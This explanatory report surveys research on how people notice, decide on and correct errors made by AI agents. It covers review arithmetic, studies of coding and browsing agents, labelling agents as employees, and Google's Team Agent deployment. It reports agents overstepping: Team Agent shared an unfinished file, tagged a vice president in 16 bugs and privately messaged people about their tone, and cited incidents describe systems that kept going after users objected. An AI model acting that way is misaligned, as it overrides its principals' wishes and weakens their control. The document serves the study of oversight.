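To correct an agent's error, a person has to notice it, decide to step in, and repair it. If an agent prepares a payment to a packaging supplier using a new account number that is wrong, a clerk may overlook the number, see it but assume that somebody has already checked it, or stop the payment and then type in another wrong number.

### The arithmetic of review

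The detection rate is the share of an agent's errors that a reviewer catches. The rate of mistaken reversals is the share of the agent's correct actions that the reviewer wrongly undoes or changes.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors corrects 30 and misses 20. If she also wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct actions, she adds 19 errors. That leaves 39 errors, 11 fewer than without review. Now suppose a better agent makes only 20 errors. The same reviewer corrects 12 and misses 8, but she also reverses about 20 of the 980 correct actions. About 28 errors remain, more than the 20 there would have been without review.

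| Errors before review | Caught | Missed | Correct actions reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 19.6 | 27.6 |

Let *e* be the share of actions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *r* the rate of mistaken reversals. Review reduces the number of errors when *de* > *r*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to

*e* > *r* / (*r* + *d*).

This reviewer reduces total errors only if the agent makes more than about 32 errors per 1,000 actions (3.2%). To improve on the agent that makes 20, she would have to catch more than 98% of its errors or mistakenly reverse only about 1.2% of its correct actions. Reducing mistaken reversals is probably easier. The company could, for example, require her to find a document that supports each reversal.

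This calculation assumes that all errors cost the same, but paying a fraudster €9,400 is much worse than holding a genuine bill for a day. In the second case, the reviewer prevents 12 errors and creates 19.6. Her review still benefits the company if the agent's errors cost, on average, more than about 1.6 times as much as hers, ignoring the value of her time. The calculation also assumes that she fixes every error she catches and stays equally alert when errors become rare.

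### Noticing an error

Research on older kinds of automation gives reason to doubt that people stay alert. The National Academies committee cites Onnasch and co-authors (2014), who found that more automation improves results while everything works, but people depend on it more and may recover less well when it fails. This is sometimes called the lumberjack effect. The committee explains that people lose awareness of the situation as a system does more, partly because they turn to other tasks. Intermediate levels of automation help but generally don't solve the problem.

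In some experiments, people did the work themselves again for limited periods, which kept them more engaged and helped them retain their skills. The invoice company could similarly have the clerk process one day's invoices by hand each week. She would then be less likely to lose her skills in the way Bainbridge described, but the agent would save the company less time.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and co-authors, 2021) tested whether explaining an AI's recommendations helps people make better decisions. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Its help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

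In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them make their own decision first. In their experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that lets its staff choose a design might end up with the least effective one.

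Both experiments concerned advice on single decisions, but an agent's work can contain many decisions, any of which may be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks using a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect, an error that those tests did not reveal, in the other two. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

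In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance that should have been zero but wasn't.

The researchers traced how far participants got with the 71 silent defects for which they had results.

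| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant made some check beyond running the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something that could go wrong in this particular task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, but many checks were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognize what it meant. When they recognized a defect, they usually repaired it.

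Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to repair. The company therefore could not find the clerk's missed errors by asking which approvals she felt unsure about. Programming skill was a better guide, as beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

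Success rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognize the defect. Seeing the results of their first three solutions may have helped, but everyone received this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, occasional visible failures would not keep an agent's users alert for long.

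### Making an agent's work easier to check

A clearer record of an agent's steps could help people check its work better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats for this record, using work done by Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Users found Magentic-UI's standard record, which lists each action with text and screenshots, long and repetitive.

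In one study, 12 people used three shorter formats to judge whether the agent had answered questions correctly.

| Format | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 8% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 17% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 0% | 8.7 minutes |

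The comparison is rough because each format came with different questions and each figure in the third column is based on only 12 judgements. Participants also thought aloud, which probably slowed them down, but their comments help to explain the flowchart's poor result. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable. The clerk might approve a payment to a fraudster's account because the agent had matched the order, checked the amount and chosen the right date.

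The researchers then linked the checklist to the full record and compared this interface with the standard one. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that they rejected two right answers with the standard interface and none with the new one. When they caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

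The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. It showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if it had not. At the invoice desk, a tick beside "account verified" should therefore depend on the result of the clerk's telephone call, which the agent cannot produce by itself.

The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand. A working product would have to generate them, and an agent that overlooks an assumption while doing the task may well leave it off the list too. Participants could use a web browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

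*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. In these experiments, between half and two-thirds of the agent's results were wrong, far more than a company would tolerate. If people check less carefully when errors are rare, they may catch a smaller share of them at work.

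*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who introduced and who caught errors when a person worked with a lead agent and several others, called cogs, on three X-ray experiments. The person detected 12% of the cogs' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These figures are not directly comparable with the detection rates above, because the agents were also catching errors and the figures cannot include errors that everyone missed.

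Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could see whether a result made physical and scientific sense. The person's errors were mostly slips, misread status information or inaccurate estimates. This suggests that human reviewers should handle the checks that require knowledge outside the record. The clerk, for example, should check whether the cleaners came and let software compare the invoice totals.

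### Deciding to step in

People do not always act on the problems they notice. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used Magentic-UI on several tasks at once. One saw that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website to look up ticket prices, but decided to trust it anyway. Another asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six, and considered that good enough.

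Deciding not to look for one more recipe may have been sensible, since finding it might not have been worth the effort. Leaving the price unchecked is harder to defend, because the participant had a reason to doubt it. Experiments that count every uncorrected error as a failure of oversight do not distinguish between these two decisions.

A person who decides to intervene may also be unable to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving AI. In 60, the failure was visible, but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, an intervention or handoff failed, most often because the system continued after the user objected. These are reported incidents, so they do not show how often interventions fail in ordinary use.

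Developers can give people a chance to intervene by making the agent wait. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the user must accept a plan before work begins, can pause the agent at any time, and must approve high-stakes actions. The agent asks for help only when it needs clarification or when other parts of the system have failed. The developers chose this rule through informal testing because they had no measure of when an interruption was justified.

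An approval request forces the clerk to decide, but it does not help her notice the new account number. It can also offer too few choices. Several participants who received such requests wanted to be able to propose an alternative as well as accept or reject the agent's action. The clerk, for example, might want to hold the payment until she has called the supplier. If she can only pay or cancel, she may approve a payment she doubts or cancel a genuine bill.

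### Repairing a plan before work begins

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it is enough for people to correct an agent's plan and then leave it to work. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight.

The researchers randomly varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent while it carried the plan out. During execution, a participant could approve each action, give the agent feedback, or specify a different action herself. These are the shares of tasks with a correct final result, for all six tasks and for three that show the main differences:

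| Human involvement | Exchange currency | Set alarms | Plan a trip to Japan | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 6% | 54% |
| Execution only | 0% | 89% | 23% | 53% |
| Planning only | 10% | 75% | 3% | 47% |
| Both | 13% | 82% | 22% | 56% |

The overall differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless somebody split the step. People who could edit the plan sometimes did so, but about nine in ten still failed.

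The alarm task shows the opposite risk. The agent's plan was already correct, and people who could edit it made the result worse on average, as in mistaken reversals. Editing lowered the plan's average quality on all three tasks that began with a perfect plan.

People were also poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Those who could not edit the plans had to say whether they trusted each one to produce a correct outcome. On average across the published figures, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the perfect ones. Some of their trust in the flawed plans was justified, because those plans did not always lead to a wrong result. But they distrusted the currency plan in at most 20% of cases, even though it always failed in these groups.

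In about a third of the 717 tasks with a perfect plan, the agent still produced the wrong result. Most often, it supplied a wrong detail, such as an incorrect date or amount, or failed to produce a valid action. Likewise, the invoice agent might correctly plan to pay each supplier on the due date but then enter the wrong account number.

Current agents are much more capable than GPT-3.5, so these success rates are out of date, but the result about editing may still hold. As agents make better plans, people have fewer flaws to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse, as in the calculation with 20 errors.

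### Correcting an agent while it works

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents during execution because reviewing the output alone does not reliably catch the agents' errors. The task involving a trip to Japan gives their argument some support. The agent had a correct plan but usually chose an itinerary that did not meet the user's requirements. When people could correct its actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Of the six tasks, this was the only one in which involvement during execution made a reliable difference to the final result.

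He and colleagues did not let participants return to the plan once work had started, so someone who saw that the agent had missed a currency transaction could not add a step for it. Newer systems remove this restriction. In Magentic-UI, a user can pause the agent, operate its browser, change the remaining steps and then let it continue.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets scientists share work with an AI agent. The agent proposes a plan inside the scientist's document, and she can assign each step to herself or to the agent. She can also edit the result of a step, run it again, or change later steps based on what she has learned. For example, if the agent misses a relevant paper during a literature search, she can add it before the agent writes a summary.

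In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave them more control over the agent than a chat interface did and was no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it for a week and valued being able to divide the work explicitly. The invoice company could likewise assign the clerk to call the packaging supplier and have the agent wait for the result, which would also improve role clarity. But these results do not show that people with more control notice more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction.

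The evaluations of Magentic-UI leave a similar gap. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on standard benchmarks, with simulated users, and against security attacks, and they interviewed real users. Tests with simulated users can show whether the agent makes good use of help, but not whether a busy person would notice that the agent needs help.

Even people with good controls may not know the right result. In the study with 12 Magentic-UI users, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Participants noticed this in three cases, but none of them worked out the correct answer. They could have paused the agent or taken over its browser, but they lacked the price. Participants asked for a way to return to the faulty step, change it and continue from there. Johnson and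 colleagues' robotics team had needed almost the same feature to lift the hose.

### What correction costs in time

Correcting individual steps during the work has the best support of the features tested with agents, although most of it comes from one task. Editing plans is useful mainly when the company already expects them to be flawed. Both take time. The study by He and colleagues was expected to last 30 minutes, and participants who were involved in both stages were paid for another ten, or about 100 seconds more per task. Their success rate was 56% instead of 54%, and they reported a heavier mental load.

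Careful checking also takes time. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. The extra five minutes include the repair, so the difference does not mean that everyone would have succeeded by working more slowly. But participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Measuring reviewers by how many items they clear per hour would discourage careful checking.

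The checklist that linked to the agent's full record saved time but didn't help people catch more errors. Participants still took an average of 3.7 minutes per answer. At that pace, the clerk would need more than 12 hours a week to check 200 invoices. Routine bills should be quicker to judge than the questions in the experiment, but reviewing every one thoroughly could still use up much of the time the agent saves.

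The company could instead have the clerk review fewer actions. Suppose a simple rule, such as "new account or unusual amount", selects 100 of the agent's 1,000 actions, and these contain 15 of its 20 errors. At the same rates as before, she catches nine errors and wrongly reverses about two correct actions, so about 13 errors remain. Reviewing all 1,000 actions left 28 errors and would take about ten times as long. The five errors outside the selection go through without review, so the company should write the rule to include the payments where an error would do the most harm.

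## Experiments and surveys on calling an agent a teammate

How carefully a clerk checks an agent's payments may also depend on what her company calls the agent. She may see a wrong payment as her own mistake if she thinks of the agent as software, but as the agent's mistake if the company introduced it as Nora from accounts payable. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed managers about such labels and then tested whether a label changes how well they check a document.

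### How common the label is

The survey covered 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance who regularly reviewed documents. The researchers recruited them through a professional network. 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their organization lists AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. These are percentages of respondents, not of companies. Listing agents was more common in large firms and in technology and finance.

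The preliminary draft of March 2026 dates the survey to January 2025. The year should probably be 2026, because The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that Wiles first came across the practice the previous October. Two human resources executives had told a conference that treating agents like real employees increased productivity.

Many companies describe AI in more than one way. Among managers whose organizations included agents on the org chart, 51% said their organization framed AI as a teammate and 76% said it framed AI as a tool.

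Wiles and colleagues illustrate the idea of an "AI employee" with an imaginary accounts payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and can schedule routine invoices for the next payment run, but a manager must approve them before the company pays them. Real companies often introduce the teammate label (the name, title and reviews) at the same time as they change how the work is arranged, including what the agent is permitted to do. Comparing companies with and without AI employees therefore cannot isolate the effect of the label.

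### The same documents with three different authors

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers had put errors into every document, and they gave each manager one of three randomly chosen accounts of who had drafted the documents.

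| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted them | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time together | The manager started using it recently | Six months on the team | Six months on the team |
| Position | None given | Direct report, on the organizational chart | Direct report, on the organizational chart |

These accounts differ in more than the words "tool" and "employee". A manager might check ALEX-3's work less carefully because it has been on the team for six months without any mention of trouble, or because she did not produce the drafts herself. The experiment therefore tested the label together with these other details. Companies probably introduce AI employees with similar details, but the results do not show whether renaming an agent alone would change how people check its work.

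Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 people who failed an attention check, which left 813. The results on error detection cover the 713 of these who submitted reviewed documents. The main score, from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the errors that a manager flagged and the share of her flags that marked real errors. Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organization's leaders.

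The table shows the results for managers who read about an AI tool and, in brackets, the change among those who read about an AI employee.

| Outcome | All managers | Firms without listed agents | Firms with listed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score | 0.48 (−0.004) | 0.49 (+0.015) | 0.44 (−0.069) |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them | 46% (+3 points) | 45% (−3 points) | 50% (+22 points) |
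| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59 points (−2) | 62 points (+1) | 51 points (−9) |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14 points (+3) | 12 points (+2) | 19 points (+8) |

Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The margin of error allows for an average fall in the error-detection score of about 0.04 or a rise of about 0.03, so a large average effect on checking is unlikely. About a quarter of managers in the tool group could not correctly say who had drafted the documents, so some managers may not have taken in the account they read, which could have hidden a small effect.

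Among managers whose firms already list agents, the account that described the AI as an employee lowered the error-detection score by 16%. These managers caught about 30 of every 100 errors, compared with 37 when they read about a tool, and a larger share of the items they flagged were not errors. The employee account also raised requests for further review by 44% and shifted accountability from the manager to the AI.

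Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label matters only where it is credible. A manager who has never seen an agent on an org chart may treat ALEX-3 as fictional, while a manager whose firm lists agents there may treat it as a colleague responsible for its own work. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", a gap between who seems responsible and who can bear the consequences.

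### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The researchers randomly assigned the accounts that managers read, but not whether their firms listed agents. Firms that list agents differ from others in many ways, any of which could explain why their managers reacted differently. These managers were less senior on average and scored slightly lower even when they read about a tool. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily use of AI, the technology industry or a large workforce produced the same pattern, and none did. This makes those three explanations less likely, but differences that the survey did not measure could still explain the result.

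The subgroup is also small. If it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each account. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two kinds of firm is strongest for requests for review and weaker for error detection. For accountability, the difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level. A second experiment that recruited only managers from firms with listed agents would be a much better test.

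Describing the author as a human employee produced no comparable fall in error detection in these firms. If the subgroup result is real, neither calling the author an employee nor saying it has been on the team for six months is enough to make managers careless. The effect seems to depend on applying that description to an AI.

### Whether managers were passing the buck

Almost every manager asked for a second review when they could do so without penalty, so Wiles and colleagues tied these requests to reward tickets. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. The increase of 22 percentage points comes from this version.

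Kropp, a co-author from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), told Fortune (2026) that the people making the requests were "passing the buck" and creating work for others. Wiles similarly said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that the managers seemed to feel the work was already not their job.

In the draft, managers in this subgroup who read about an AI employee were also better at judging when to ask for help, although they checked less well than those who read about a tool. Under the experiment's rules, managers ought to ask for help if they had caught fewer than half the errors, as most of this subgroup probably had. Those who read about an AI employee made the choice that suited their performance about 17 percentage points more often.

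At work, this could still do more harm than good. If the clerk skims 200 payments and sends them all to the finance manager, the company pays for two reviews, and the manager may assume that the clerk has already checked the payments carefully. But a clerk who knows her check was poor and asks for help does less harm than one who approves the payments anyway, so a company should not simply discourage such requests.

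### Why press accounts differ from the paper

Press accounts give several figures for the same result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of an article by members of the research team, states that managers identified 18% fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers. However, 1,261 is the number of people in the survey, not the experiment. The summary also omits that there was no average effect and that the effect appeared only among the minority from firms with listed agents.

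The 18% figure probably comes from a different measure. The 16% in the draft refers to the combined score, which also accounts for false alarms. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a drop of about 19%. The researchers' statistical model implies a starting share of about 39%, which would make the drop 18%.

Other accounts follow the paper more closely. HCAMag, describing a July 2026 version, reports that the label barely mattered for most managers and gives a figure of 16% for those whose firms list agents. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* also reports that the differences were generally insignificant. So does a Japanese report, HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, but it gives 17% instead of 16% and draws on a version of the paper with a different subtitle.

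The claims about morale need similar care. In a short summary for BCG's research institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list damage to professional identity and trust among the findings of a randomized experiment, but the evidence for this in the March draft is a set of correlations from the survey. Managers whose leaders framed AI as a teammate or employee were more optimistic about AI and keener to adopt it, but they worried more about their jobs and trusted their company's use of AI less. This framing might cause these attitudes, or leaders who plan to replace staff might be more likely to use it.

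The experiment found no reliable effect on worries about job security. It also found no increase in managers' wish to adopt AI, although companies cite encouraging adoption as one reason for using the label. The share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee was 58%, and reading about ALEX-3 raised it by 11 percentage points. The label may therefore make the idea of an AI employee more acceptable without making people more eager to use AI.

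### When people take more of the blame

Other experiments suggest that working with AI can make people seem more responsible for a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The human's partner was either another human or an AI, and the story didn't show which of them had caused the problem. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how responsible the human was. In some versions they imagined being that human, and in others they judged someone else.

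| Study | Whom participants judged | Rating with a human partner | Rating with an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

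Nyilasy and colleagues had reasons to expect the opposite. People often distrust algorithms and tend to excuse themselves when the cause of a failure is unclear. The second tendency still appeared in the fourth study, where participants rated themselves eight to ten points less responsible than they rated others in the same position. Having an AI partner raised their self-ratings by about as much, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

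The proposed explanation is that people think an AI has less autonomy than a human colleague. They see it as working within instructions and limits others have set, and conclude that the human could have questioned or overruled it. The second study supported this. Later studies found no support for two alternatives: that people felt an AI partner threatened their self-worth, or that they were judging whether the AI had a mind.

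The effect appeared in all four studies, for judgements of oneself and of others, and after both serious and minor harm. But every study concerned bank loans, and the participants only imagined having the job, so they did not risk losing it. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, although they have published their data.

### How both findings can be true

Wiles and colleagues found that some managers held themselves less accountable, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held the human more responsible. Both results can be right because the first study compared an AI employee with an AI tool, and the second compared an AI partner with a human one. Suppose the clerk would accept 40 points of responsibility for a wrong payment if she worked with a human colleague, 55 if she used an AI tool, and 48 if her company called the same software Nora. Her responsibility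 would rise by eight points if Nora replaced the colleague and fall by seven if the company renamed the tool Nora.

The human-employee group in the managers' experiment allows a rough check. In firms without listed agents, managers took about four points more accountability for an AI employee's drafts than for a human employee's. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but it could be due to chance. In firms with listed agents, managers took about six points less. That estimate holds only if the human-employee account had the same effect in both kinds of firm, which may not be true.

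Perceived autonomy might explain why the firms differ. Giving an agent a job description, a manager and a place on the org chart may make it seem more autonomous, so people would have less reason to blame the human beside it for its mistakes. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could give the loan team's AI a formal position in some versions of the story and compare the responses.

The two experiments also measured different behaviour. The managers had real documents to check and assigned accountability when no one had been harmed. The participants in the loan studies had nothing to check and judged a harmful mistake that had already happened. A person can neglect a check because the work seems to be a teammate's and still feel responsible after money has been lost.

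The combination could be especially unfair to the clerk. The label might lead her to check less, while her finance manager blames her more than he would if she had worked with a human colleague. If she also had too little time or authority to change the agent's decisions, she would face an accountability-authority asymmetry. There is some evidence for both less checking and more blame, but it comes from separate groups of participants, and no study has observed both in one workplace.

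### Whom managers would hold responsible

Managers do not agree on who should answer for an agent's mistake. Researchers at the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, asked more than 1,000 business leaders about this for a report published in October 2026, *The Adaptive Advantage*. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives these approximate results:

| Who should answer for a serious mistake | Share of respondents |
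|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | One quarter |
| That employee's manager | One quarter |
| The company's risk team | One quarter |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
| Unsure | 10% |

Two sources word the first answer differently. Entrepreneur refers to the employee using the agent, while *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, refers to the employee who deploys it. At the invoice desk these could be two people, the clerk who works with the agent and the colleague who configured it. The answers show what managers think should happen, which may not match what the law requires.

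The 1,000 respondents could disagree even if every company had a clear rule, since one firm might hold the employee accountable and another the risk team. However, Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the report, told Bloomberg that senior leaders most often reply that they have never thought about the question, which suggests that many companies have no rule.

Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that in the same survey, 48% of managers let AI do the work but require a person's approval before anything takes effect, and 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts. The other 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks. Most of these managers therefore rely on a person to catch mistakes before they do harm, so it is important that this person knows checking is their job.

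Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a human owner for every agent, setting minimum standards for review, and using second reviews to supplement careful checking, not replace it. Their experiment tested none of these measures. The first has some support from older psychological research they cite, which shows that people examine information more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. An owner also needs authority that matches the responsibility, so if the company makes the clerk the owner of Nora, she should be able to stop payments and have the €10,000 rule changed.

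## Evidence from agents in everyday use

In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers spent 20 minutes checking documents attributed to a fictitious agent. At work, people may use a real agent for months, and they can change its permissions, ignore it, or move their conversations to a place it cannot read. Researchers have studied this everyday use by interviewing workers, reading online discussions, and analysing software records of approvals, interruptions and reviews.

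### Google's Team Agent

The most detailed interviews come from inside Google, where Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*. Team Agent took part in the group chats, shared documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams, and produced more than 11,000 responses over five months.

Team Agent had a great deal of initiative. If people mentioned a software fault in a chat, it could file a bug report without being asked. It could also schedule meetings, create documents, and privately message people about the tone of their remarks. Its developers instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. The agent was therefore labeled a teammate, and the work was also arranged partly as teaming, since both people and the agent could take the initiative in the same shared spaces.

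A team could give the agent the same access as a human colleague, subject to these controls:

| Control | Who used it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consent agreement | Each team member | Everyone signed before the agent joined the team |
| Default access | A team administrator | Chose which folders, documents and groups of bugs the agent could open |
| File permissions | Each team member | Gave or refused access to a file, as with a colleague |
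| List for private messages | The team | Limited whom the agent could message first |
| The tag "#NoAgent" | Any team member | Kept the agent from reading a message, document or bug |
| Removal from a chat | The team | Ended the agent's access to that chat |

The developers also kept whatever a person told the agent privately out of its group conversations.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Eleven of the people were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the number of complaints about a problem does not measure how common it was.

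Some of Qadri's co-authors developed Team Agent, but the interviewers did not. The interviewers chose the participants, analysed the interviews and framed the paper themselves. The developers saw only anonymized quotes and final conclusions, then reviewed the finished paper and added technical details. This separation protects the analysis to some extent, but the interviewers, developers and participants all had the same employer, and employees might hesitate to criticize a colleague's project. The interviews contain plenty of criticism, but an outside team would be better placed to judge whether the agent was worth having.

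### When permission was not enough

In many of the failures participants described, Team Agent did something its permissions allowed. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, Team Agent posted a link to it. The agent had access to the file but did not detect that the participant wasn't ready to show it to anyone.

In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 bugs. Qadri and colleagues explain that the agent confused belonging to the organization with being involved in its daily work. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it copied the finance director on every doubtful bill because she is listed in the department's directory.

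The agent caused similar trouble in shared documents. It treated every file in a folder as equally current, so it confidently quoted old notes and reported differences between drafts as contradictions. One team's developers arrived in the morning to notifications about a series of such comments, and dealing with them took time away from their work. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody read. Qadri and colleagues add that existing office software had no easy way to isolate and undo all the agent's changes.

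It was also unclear whose instructions the agent should follow. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Theories of joint work require that people can redirect an agent, but they deal less with cases where several people redirect it differently. If one clerk tells the invoice agent to hold the packaging payment and another tells it to pay, the company needs a rule about whose instruction counts, or the agent may follow the most recent one.

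Another problem was that it became less clear who was responsible for what, as in the fraud at the invoice desk. When someone asked for help in a group chat, Team Agent sometimes replied first, and colleagues then assumed the request was being handled and did not answer. The participant who described this called it a "bystander effect" and said the agent was not helping at all.

One control, keeping private conversations out of the group chat, protected people but also stopped the agent from using background information with discretion, as a good program manager would. Other participants worried about the opposite risk, that an agent with one memory for several chats would carry information from a group of 20 people into a group of 1,500.

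The private-message list did not always work as intended either. Team Agent was built to send private messages only to people on a list the team had approved, but one participant complained that nobody on the team had agreed to receive them. An administrator may have set up the list without explaining it. A permission can therefore be set correctly in the software without the person it protects knowing about it.

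Several participants said they felt watched, especially after the agent had privately commented on someone's tone. One felt pressure to be positive all the time, and others moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. This may have protected their privacy, but it also left the agent with less context about the team, which could make its later interruptions even less well informed.

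### Successes and the case for earned initiative

The same initiative also produced the agent's best results. It found a design document that an employee had sent a month earlier and colleagues had lost track of in the chat, and a technical lead then approved the document. It uncovered a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to continue in a side thread, and one participant called it a "lifesaver".

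Turning off the agent's initiative would have prevented the 16 tags but might also have left the design document unread. Several participants preferred to let an agent earn initiative gradually. One said a junior employee gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Another complained that Team Agent had "asserted its space" without earning it. Some teams had already tried this approach by giving the agent only low-risk jobs in their own chats, where they could correct its mistakes.

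Qadri and colleagues recommend building this into the software, so that a team starts with tight limits and loosens them as the agent proves reliable. This fits Horvitz's rule that an agent should act alone only when it is likely enough to be right for the stakes involved, since its past work is evidence of how likely that is. But the researchers did not compare teams that started with tight limits to teams that did not, so the proposal is still untested.

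An agent's good record in one kind of work may also be a poor guide to how well it does another. Participants noticed that Team Agent could be excellent at finding faults in code but poor at judging social situations, a combination they would not expect in a person. The company should therefore make its agent earn each permission separately. Success at matching invoices would not justify letting it approve new bank accounts, and a new model version might need to earn its permissions again.

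Some permissions would take years to earn. Suppose the company will let the agent approve changed accounts alone only if it is right at least 99.3% of the time, the threshold calculated earlier for very costly mistakes. Even 100 correct decisions in a row would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%. To be 95% confident that the agent meets the threshold, the company would need to see about 430 correct decisions in a row. If only two invoices a week have a changed account, this would take more than four years. This is another reason to have the agent ask about every changed account.

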